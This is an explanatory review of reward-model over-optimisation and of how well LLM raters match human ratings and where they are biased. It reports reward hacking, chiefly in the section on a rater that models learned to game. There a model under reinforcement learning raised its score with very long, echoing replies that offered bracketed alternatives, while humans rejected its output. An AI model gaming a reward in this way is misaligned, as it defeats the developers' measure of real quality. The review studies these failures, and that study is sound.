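*A* is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of those ratings. *B* depends on how good the replies with extreme scores are. If two metrics both have a correlation of 0.5 with ratings whose standard deviation is 1, *A* is 0.71 for both. At *K* = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.22 if *B* is 0, but only 0.12 if *B* is −1. The second metric is just as good on average, but less reliable among the replies it scores highest, which optimisation selects. Choi and colleagues tested the formula on summaries, translations and stories only up to *K* = 0.1,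 so it doesn't predict what happens under heavy optimisation.

### Slowing the decline

One response is to collect new preferences on the chatbot's latest replies and retrain the reward model on them, so that it learns to recognise replies that exploit its flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

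Collecting more data at the start also has diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score reached before any decline grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest model), so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth is very slow under both.

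Developers can also combine several reward models, so that a bad reply scores well only if all of them overrate it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that such ensembles are more robust on unfamiliar replies but still make errors that a chatbot can exploit. As with a panel of LLM raters, the benefit is smaller if the models make the same mistakes.

Regularisation limits how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence. Too strong a penalty also prevents real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied its strength, the gold rating peaked below 400 with the strongest penalty and above 1,100 with the weakest. Yang and colleagues instead regularised the reward by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step, so that the chatbot couldn't rely on satisfying the same easy item every time. On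 the science questions, dropping about half the items raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, although the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

The peak barely changed on the medical questions (31.5% with this method, 31.2% without). Stopping the original run at its peak would therefore have worked about as well there, but a developer can find the peak only with a measure not used in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of raters as the training.

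## How closely LLM raters match human ratings of chat replies

LLM raters became the usual choice for scoring chat replies partly because of two results from 2023. A prompted model beat trained metrics in a public contest, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

### The results that changed practice

In the DSTC11 contest, teams submitted metrics for replies in English, Chinese and Spanish. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry. The team asked the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on one quality at a time and to output only the score. They also trained several BERT-type networks, for example to recognise garbled replies and replies from the wrong conversation. The table shows Spearman correlations with human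 ratings, averaged over appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance.

| Metric | English | Chinese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT, prompted directly | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Both combined | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

ChatGPT's lead was large in English but small in the other two languages. In Spanish, another team's metric reached 0.56, slightly more than ChatGPT alone. Still, Mendonça and colleagues had spent months on their trained networks and only about a day on the prompts, so training a metric did not seem worth the extra time.

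They also read every reply that ChatGPT and the annotators had rated more than three points apart. ChatGPT had given the lower rating each time. In one conversation, a chatbot mentions an oversized tennis racquet "manufactured by weed". The annotators gave the reply 4.7 for appropriateness and ChatGPT gave it 1, explaining that some people might find weed inappropriate. "Weed" is probably the name of a racquet maker. ChatGPT also tended to give low scores for richness of content to replies it considered irrelevant, so it didn't rate the qualities independently.

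In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices between two replies with people's choices. They wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from creative writing to maths, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. The finding also held for about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users.

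Some of these pairs were easy to judge. In one example, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, repeats three times that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a version trained for chat, explains the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, as nearly anyone would. Agreement on pairs like this is weak evidence that a rater can choose between two good answers.

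### Thirty models and six sets of ratings

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) later ran a much broader test of single replies in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*. They tested 30 models (ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and 28 open models) on six datasets with 3,901 replies in total, including the FED replies and both USR sets. They added GPT-4 for part of the comparison.

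Many of the datasets had no human ratings for some of the qualities, so the researchers used GPT-4 to supply the missing ratings. Most of their figures therefore measure agreement with a mixture of human and GPT-4 ratings. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings alone.

| Rater | Relevance | Specificity | Interest | Understandability | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
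| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Tulu-13B (best open model on average) | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 matched human ratings best on everything except specificity, where ChatGPT had a small lead. That lead could easily be due to chance, because the only human ratings of specificity are for 375 replies in the FED set. But all four models agreed with people less on specificity than on relevance.

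Including GPT-4's ratings would have hidden much of this weakness. With them, ChatGPT's correlation for specificity rises from 0.41 to 0.58 and PaLM 2's from 0.32 to 0.56, while ChatGPT's correlation for relevance barely changes. The added ratings cover different replies, which may explain part of the rise. Language models may also rate specificity more like one another than like people.

People had rated overall quality in all six datasets, so those results don't depend on GPT-4. Training a model to follow instructions made it a much better rater. LLaMA-7B had a correlation of only 0.02 with the overall ratings, while Alpaca-7B, the same model after such training, reached 0.39. In most cases, averaging a model's scores for the four qualities predicted overall quality at least as well as asking it for an overall score. Averaging raised ChatGPT's correlation from 0.54 to 0.56 and that of Chimera,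 an open model, from 0.40 to 0.48.

### Damaging good replies on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, in which they damaged good replies in known ways and checked whether the scores fell. They calculated the share of cases in which a model noticed the damage:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i - p_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

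$q_i$ is the score of the original reply, $p_i$ is the score of the damaged one, and *N* is the number of replies. The threshold θ was 0.3 for random replies and 0.2 for the other kinds of damage. If a contradiction lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.65, the drop of 0.15 doesn't count because it is below 0.2.

The test covered seven models but not GPT-4. The last column of the table shows the highest figure in each row among the five open models, and the model with that figure varies between rows.

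| Damage | Score that should fall | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply from elsewhere | Relevance | 62% | 39% | 43% |
| Wrong pronoun | Relevance | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Wrong name | Relevance | 39% | 16% | 34% |
| Contradiction | Relevance | 53% | 10% | 54% |
| Repetition | Understandability | 13% | 14% | 7% |
| Unnatural paraphrase | Understandability | 31% | 45% | 25% |
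| Dull reply | Interest | 43% | 11% | 26% |
| Dull reply | Specificity | 41% | 26% | 19% |

Even the best model missed a random reply in almost four cases out of ten. The models did especially badly on repetition, but that may partly reflect a flaw in the test, because a reply that repeats itself can still be understandable. A model that gives all replies similar scores can also fail because the differences fall short of the threshold, even if it ranks the damaged reply lower every time.

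ChatGPT's scores correlated slightly better with human ratings than PaLM 2's did on average (0.48 against 0.45), but ChatGPT detected far less of the damage. A developer who wants to catch a particular kind of mistake should therefore test for it directly rather than rely on a correlation with general ratings.

### Mistakes that current chatbots make

Most of the replies in these datasets came from outdated chatbots, whose mistakes are easier to spot than those of current ones. Mendonça and colleagues provide a harder test with 100 conversations in which their annotators found no language errors, all written by GPT-3.5 and taken from a large collection called SODA. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the annotators' overall ratings, far below the 0.71 that LLM-Eval's developers had reported for whole conversations in the FED data. The annotators were fairly consistent, since each one's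 ratings correlated at 0.74 on average with the mean of all three.

GPT-4 had particular trouble with contradictions. The annotators judged 12 of the 100 conversations incoherent. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4 marked six incoherent, and only two of these were among the annotators' 12. In one that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then reassures the other that "it's not like we're moving to different countries". The annotators gave this conversation 2 out of 5, and GPT-4 gave it 5.

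Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators came from different standards. GPT-4 was sometimes strict for reasons the annotators hadn't considered. In one conversation, someone wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented. GPT-4 objected that catalytic converters already exist, which is true, but the annotators were judging common sense, not technical knowledge.

These were ratings of whole conversations. To test raters on single replies, *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) used GPT-4 to assess 122,648 replies from 10,000 SODA conversations. GPT-4 first checked each reply for a set list of problems, such as contradictions, lapses of common sense and repetition, then rated it from 1 to 5. This cost about one cent per reply, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a person. GPT-4 found no problem in about three quarters of the replies.

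To check GPT-4's labels against human judgements, the researchers had five annotators rate 100 of the replies. GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' average, and the individual annotators' ratings had a mean correlation of 0.75 with that average. The annotators then saw the problems GPT-4 had listed and could change their ratings. GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.82, but 0.73 is the better estimate because GPT-4's list had influenced the annotators' revised ratings.

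In a separate check of 200 replies, annotators accepted 86% of GPT-4's findings about problems, but they often disagreed with each other about which findings were right (average kappa 0.36). In one published example that shows why, a woman says she may not find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then says her current job doesn't pay very well. GPT-4 called this a contradiction and gave the reply 2 out of 5, although both statements could easily be true.

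Asking GPT-4 to look for specific problems first may partly explain the large rise from 0.38 on whole conversations to 0.73 on single replies. However, the two studies used different samples, annotators and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Smaller models did much worse on the new data. GPT-3.5's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4's labels. On the old FED replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been almost equal, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 with human ratings. This supports the view that the old replies are so easy to rate that they don't separate strong raters from weak ones. But the 0.30 measures agreement with GPT-4, so a model can score low even when many people would share its ratings. For example, GPT-4 often counted short replies such as "ok" and "sure" as a problem, though many people would accept them.

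Training on Soda-Eval's GPT-4 labels raised the correlation of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.30 to 0.59 on that dataset. On the human ratings in FED, the same training raised Phi-3-mini's correlation only from 0.45 to 0.49 and lowered Llama 3 8B's from 0.50 to 0.45. The small models learned to imitate GPT-4, but this did little to improve their agreement with human ratings, at least on older replies.

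### Agreement in 2026

By 2026, many papers that use an LLM rater include a small comparison of its ratings with human ratings, and the level of agreement depends heavily on what the rater has to judge.

Some LLM raters sort replies into categories. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted chatbots' answers about obscure facts into three classes. In *NC-Bench* (2026), two open models identified what a reply does, for example whether a chatbot repeats, paraphrases or does something else when asked to repeat itself. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the rater has a harder version of this task because it must decide what happens to a chatbot's claim after the user disputes it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5 compared two replies and could call a tie.

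Other LLM raters grade quality on a scale. *Ask or Answer* (2026) covers replies to health misinformation. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could tailor recommendations to a person's social media posts, with GPT-5.5 as one of the raters. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare a model's message with what a person said next.

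| Judgement | Study | Sample | Rater with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a factual answer | *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Answers from 4 models | kappa 0.82–0.88 | – |
| Whether a reply does the right thing | *NC-Bench* | 60 replies | kappa 0.90 | – |
| Better of two replies, or a tie | *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* | 80 pairs | 92.5% | – |
| What happens to a disputed claim | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 replies | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |
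| Quality of health replies | *Ask or Answer* | 100 replies | Spearman 0.72 | Scott's pi 0.63–0.78 |
| Fluency | *SocialPersona* | 30 replies | Spearman 0.76 | alpha 0.79 |
| Concreteness | *SocialPersona* | 30 replies | Spearman 0.65 | alpha 0.71 |
| Coverage of the user's interests | *SocialPersona* | 30 replies | Spearman 0.58 | alpha 0.65 |
| Similarity to the real message, and completeness | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 replies | above 0.5 | – |
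| Intention | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 replies | 0.34 | – |
| Style | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 replies | 0.35 | – |
| Overall quality of personalised chat | *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* | 60 replies | Pearson 0.29–0.54 | Pearson 0.44 |

Scott's pi, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The rows use different measures, so only large differences between them are informative. The samples are also small. With 30 replies, a measured correlation of 0.58 could reflect a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

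LLM raters agreed with humans most closely on narrow questions with fairly definite answers, such as the checklist items in Audio MultiChallenge, and least closely on style, intention and the overall quality of casual chat.

Agreement can still be low when raters judge factual matters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its replies from 0 to 2. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 on whether a reply matched the documents the chatbot had retrieved, but only 0.14 on whether it was correct. GPT-5.4 was given the retrieved passages, but it may have had no way to check whether they were the right ones.

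The average scores in that study suggest much closer agreement than the scores for single replies do. For matching the documents, people gave an average of 1.63 and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67, but the two often scored the same reply differently. The averages were further apart for correctness, at 1.24 for people and 1.44 for GPT-5.4.

### Where people agree, and where they don't

LLM raters tend to do better on replies that people find easy to judge. In the UPHELD data of scripted conversations, Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how many of the five annotators gave the same answer. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On these, the LLM rater matched the annotators 93% of the time when choosing between two options, but only 63% of the time on a graded scale. Asking it to explain its rating lowered agreement on the graded scale to 56%.

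In the personalised dialogue study, the models agreed with people about as much as the people agreed with each other, which wasn't very much. Two people and two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated three replies in each of 20 conversations: the original human reply and one from each of two chatbots. The correlation between the two people's ratings was 0.60 for one chatbot's replies, 0.49 for the other's and 0.22 for the human replies, an average of 0.44. The average correlation between a model's ratings and a person's ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, depending on the pair.

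The paper concludes that LLM raters can reliably approximate human judgements. A more cautious reading is that the models' ratings agreed with each person's about as well as the two people's ratings agreed with each other. Each correlation comes from only 20 replies, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the models and the people.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine annotators rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.97. If an LLM rater disagreed much with these ratings, inconsistency among the annotators would be very unlikely to be the reason.

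### A rater that models learned to game

Gandhi and colleagues wanted a rater they could use to train a model to talk like a person. They dropped two qualities, intention and style, because even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings agreed too little with people's after extensive work on the prompt. For the other two, similarity and completeness, they used Qwen2.5-3B, a much cheaper rater whose scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Opus's.

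During reinforcement learning, the model's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when it could reason before writing. But in blind comparisons with the real messages, two annotators never preferred the model's. Before this training, its win rate was 36.5%.

The model had learned to write very long messages, repeat what the other speaker had just said, and offer several possible replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others. The tricks worked less well on Opus, but the researchers never trained a model against it because of the cost. A model trained against Opus might well have learned tricks that worked on it.

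### Choosing between raters

A newer or larger model isn't always a better rater. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) tested several models on detecting problems such as misunderstandings and repetition. The older o4-mini agreed best with people. GPT-5.1 undercounted misunderstandings and overcounted repetition, while Claude Opus 4 overcounted most kinds of problems. All the models' results correlated positively with the human results, so the correlations alone would not have shown how far the models' counts differed.

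In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini both had a kappa of 0.68 with 12 human annotators. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.65, and four other models had kappas of 0.57 to 0.60. The models and annotators rated whole conversations, and there were only 37 of them, so the differences between these kappas are uncertain.

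Two LLM raters can also rank the same chatbots differently. In *SocialPersona*, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max scored the chatbots' recommendations. When the chatbots worked directly from people's posts, GPT-5.5 gave GPT-4o mini a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.13 against 2.96), while Qwen3.7-Max gave Gemini the higher average (3.25 against 3.00).

The largest disagreement over rankings was in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI tools' answers to real clinical questions, and three frontier models made the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the rest of the ranking. The average Kendall correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.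 A panel of models averaged −0.07.

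## Where LLM raters go wrong

LLM raters make some mistakes repeatedly. To isolate one, researchers usually change a single feature of the reply, such as its length or its position in the prompt, and keep the rest as similar as they can. A rater that judges only quality should give the same verdict before and after the change.

### Longer replies

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM raters often chose long replies over shorter ones that were clearer or more accurate. The effect is hard to measure in ordinary data because longer replies often contain more useful information, so raters are right to prefer them.

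*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of reply pairs to test whether LLM raters prefer length itself or useful content. In 50 pairs, one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one reply was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. Length bias was the share of padded pairs in which the rater chose the longer reply, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's figure amounts to a difference of six pairs, so it could be due to chance. All five raters chose the complete reply in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs, so even the three that favoured padding could recognise useful length.

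In a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no effect of length. They tested 21 raters on the MT-Bench pairs, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every rater. This is surprisingly low, because people often prefer longer replies, so a rater that agrees with people should show some correlation even without a bias. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against assuming that length bias has gone away.

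In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate chatbot replies from 1 to 10 in sensitive conversations, where simulated users were upset or tried to justify bad behaviour. They think long, repetitive replies raised two chatbots' scores for being specific and engaging, but their figures only partly support this. One of the two chatbots, Llama 2, averaged 170 tokens per reply and scored 7.5, while Llama 3 averaged 70 and scored 7.2. The other wordy chatbot averaged 112 tokens but scored only 6.8, and GPT-4o's own replies scored highest (8.2) with an average of just 64.

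LLM raters can also score long texts too low. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 models' essay scores with human scores. The most badly underrated essays had a median length of 674 words, compared with 340 for the whole sample.

Developers usually correct for length bias by estimating from many comparisons how much length affects the verdicts, then calculating what a chatbot's win rate would be if all replies were equally long. This corrects a chatbot's average but not the verdict on any single reply, and it can take away credit for replies that are longer because they are more complete. Changing the prompt is less reliable, because none of Soumik's strategies consistently reduced length bias across all the models.

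### The order of two replies

When an LLM rater compares two replies, its choice can depend on which comes first. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of replies from chatbots X and Y, and sees each pair in both orders.

| What the rater chooses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X's reply both times | 30 |
| Y's reply both times | 26 |
| The first reply both times | 36 |
| The second reply both times | 8 |

If X's replies always come first, X wins 30 + 36 = 66 of the 100 comparisons. If they always come second, X wins 30 + 8 = 38, so the developer's choice of order would decide which chatbot looked better. Over both orders, X wins 104 of 200 comparisons, or 52%, so the two chatbots score almost equally overall.

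Researchers measure the effect of reply order in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the replies changes the winner, here 44%. Position bias is the distance between the first reply's win rate and one half. The first reply wins 66 + 62 = 128 of 200 comparisons, or 64%, so the position bias is 0.14. If the rater chose the first position in half of the 44 unstable pairs and the second in the other half, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 44%. Order can therefore change many single verdicts even when position bias is low.

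Norman and colleagues found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Flip rates also depend on the material. Other recent measurements come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot replies containing advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). These papers use slightly different definitions, for example in how they treat ties.

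| Study | Material | Raters | Verdicts that depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench replies | 16 | 9% (median) |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench answers | 16 | 17% (median) |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | Summaries | 4 | 24–53% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Replies with advertising | 8 | 31% (mean), 24% (lowest) |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts | GPT-5.2 | 56% on one dataset |
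| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts | GPT-4o mini | 79% on another dataset |

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested raters on texts that people had already ranked and found that the order of two texts mattered mostly when they were close in quality. A rater's overall position bias was also a weak guide to how accurately it ranked the texts. Soumik calls position bias negligible, at most 0.04 for all five raters, but measured it on pairs of identical replies. Zheng and colleagues had already found that raters correctly call identical answers a tie, so this is an easier test than comparing different replies of similar quality.

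Position bias may come partly from the way language models process text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and earlier research found that this favours material near the start of the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because some raters prefer the second reply. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. Yet on the MT-Bench replies, Norman and colleagues found a position bias of just 0.041 for the same model. GPT-4o mini also mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore need to test a rater on their own task.

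Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal position bias, because a biased rater can make the same error every time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, but its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the cost. In Soumik's test on 400 MT-Bench pairs, using both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% and made little difference to most of the other raters. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, it lowered agreement for all five raters, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, because every tie counted as an error even when one of the two verdicts was right.

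Order effects can still occur when LLM raters score replies one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which the prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 and found that raters favoured certain positions in the list. Averaging over balanced orders evened out this bias and improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of rater and dataset, mostly for the raters with the strongest bias. The other four results were inconclusive.

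### The rater's own writing

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether LLM raters favoured their own answers. Such a bias is hard to detect because a strong model's own answer may deserve to be ranked first.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the ranks other models give the same answer. Every rater ranked its own answer higher than the outside raters did, even when the raters didn't know who had written which answer. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, and removing the scoring criteria from the prompt didn't weaken it.

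A model can favour its own replies because it applies the same judgements when writing and rating. For example, a model that recommends a certain treatment because it judges it to be right will also rate that recommendation highly. Familiar wording may also contribute, since a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to other text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally probable to the rater. It measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the rater favours its own outputs. Among the most probable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the rater identified as its own.

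In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of writing style by having models rate selections instead of written text. When the raters weren't told who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. When the selections were labelled, raters gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

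Some apparent self-preference is just error on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a rater chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one with how often it chooses an equally capable model's wrong answer. Suppose it chooses its own 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time. Only the five-point difference is evidence that it favours itself.

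Two studies of chatbots found no clear self-preference. In the sensitive conversations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 both rated GPT-4o's replies highest. GPT-4o's average lead over the next-best chatbot was 0.52 points when it was the rater and 0.47 when Gemini was. Three people rated 70 of the conversations, and the gap between GPT-4o's scores and theirs was no larger for GPT-4o's replies than for other chatbots'. A small bias could still have been missed, because the Spearman correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.65 for empathy but only 0.34 for ethical guidance.

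In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the study of a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first out of seven models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B also ranked it first. But GPT-5.4's lead in its own ratings was 0.07 on a two-point scale, less than the variation between repeated runs, so the paper neither confirms nor rules out self-preference.

The usual precaution is to choose a rater from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that excluding only the rater itself from the comparison may not be enough, because earlier studies found that raters also favour models from the same family, and even unrelated models that behave similarly. A rater from an outside developer can therefore still be biased towards the chatbot it most resembles.

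### Polished style

Soumik also tested formatting, using pairs of replies with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other in plain prose. The bias, calculated in the same way as for length, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This was the largest bias in the study for every rater except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted reply 57% of the time on average, while every LLM rater except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

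Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Combining this analysis with a five-part rubric and comparing the replies in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its formatting bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Overall agreement can therefore improve while a particular bias gets worse. Removing the formatting before rating addresses the bias more directly, but it also hides real differences when formatting makes long instructions easier to follow.

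Style matters more when it hides a wrong answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None wrote a legally sound judgment, and some cited laws that don't exist. The human examiners praised the style and language but marked the legal content separately. GPT-4o also graded the judgments, and its grades differed from the examiners'.

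Detail can also mislead raters. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested raters on pairs of answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the raters were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. Much of the raters' original accuracy apparently came from choosing the more informative answer.

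Model-written text may be especially hard to grade because it is usually fluent even when it is wrong. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal exams, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when it graded solutions written by people, but failed when it graded solutions written by models. Its scores for the correctness of the result had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.62 on the models' solutions. There were only 15 model-written solutions, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

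### Scores that are bunched, too high or too low

LLM raters that score one reply at a time often give nearly everything a high score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that this is because most replies look good in isolation. In its tests on pairs of replies, the one GPT-4 preferred got a strictly higher score only 50% of the time with Llama 70B and 17% of the time with InternLM2.5 20B, partly because so many scores tied. Scores also varied between runs, with at least one in five differing from the rater's most common score for that reply.

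In *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), four language models each wrote 100 short Japanese dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three online workers per dialogue rated seven qualities from 1 to 5. The best of the four models received almost constant scores. The table shows average scores for two of the qualities, and the range of Pearson correlations between Gemini's scores and the workers'.

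| Model | Empathy: Gemini | Empathy: people | Sense of security: Gemini | Sense of security: people | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| LLM-jp 13B | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| Swallow 8B | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 | 0.39 to 0.57 |

Gemini gave o3-pro perfect scores for three of the seven qualities, so no correlation could be calculated for those. The correlations for the other four were close to zero, as might be expected when the scores vary too little to compare with people's ratings. An average of 4.97 means that the 100 dialogues lost about three points in total. Gemini also rated o3-pro well above the DeepSeek model, while people rated the two about equally.

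In the dialogues where Gemini and people disagreed most, o3-pro had given polite, accurate and constructive advice, and Gemini cited these qualities when asked to explain its scores. People wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress first, and advice on how to fix a mistake could feel like extra pressure.

Gemini rated the two weakest models lower than people did, so its scores for the four models were more spread out than the human ones. A rule that gave the lowest score to dialogues in the wrong format may explain part of this. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports the opposite pattern for essays, where the LLM raters' scores were less spread out than the human ones. Essays that people scored 6 out of 6 got an average of 4.00 from the LLM raters, and essays that people scored 1 got 2.15.

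LLM raters can also be stricter than people. Twelve of the 18 models in that study scored essays lower than people did on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), average scores on a 1,000-point essay scale ranged from 30 points above human scores for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM rater and people gave the same verdict on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The rater rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, often because an answer was right but not specific enough, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected.

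In the student-policy study, GPT-5.4 gave replies higher correctness scores than people did, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against 1.24. Its scores for whether replies matched the retrieved documents were close to people's on average, but it agreed with people on those scores much less than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.40, against an average of 0.87).

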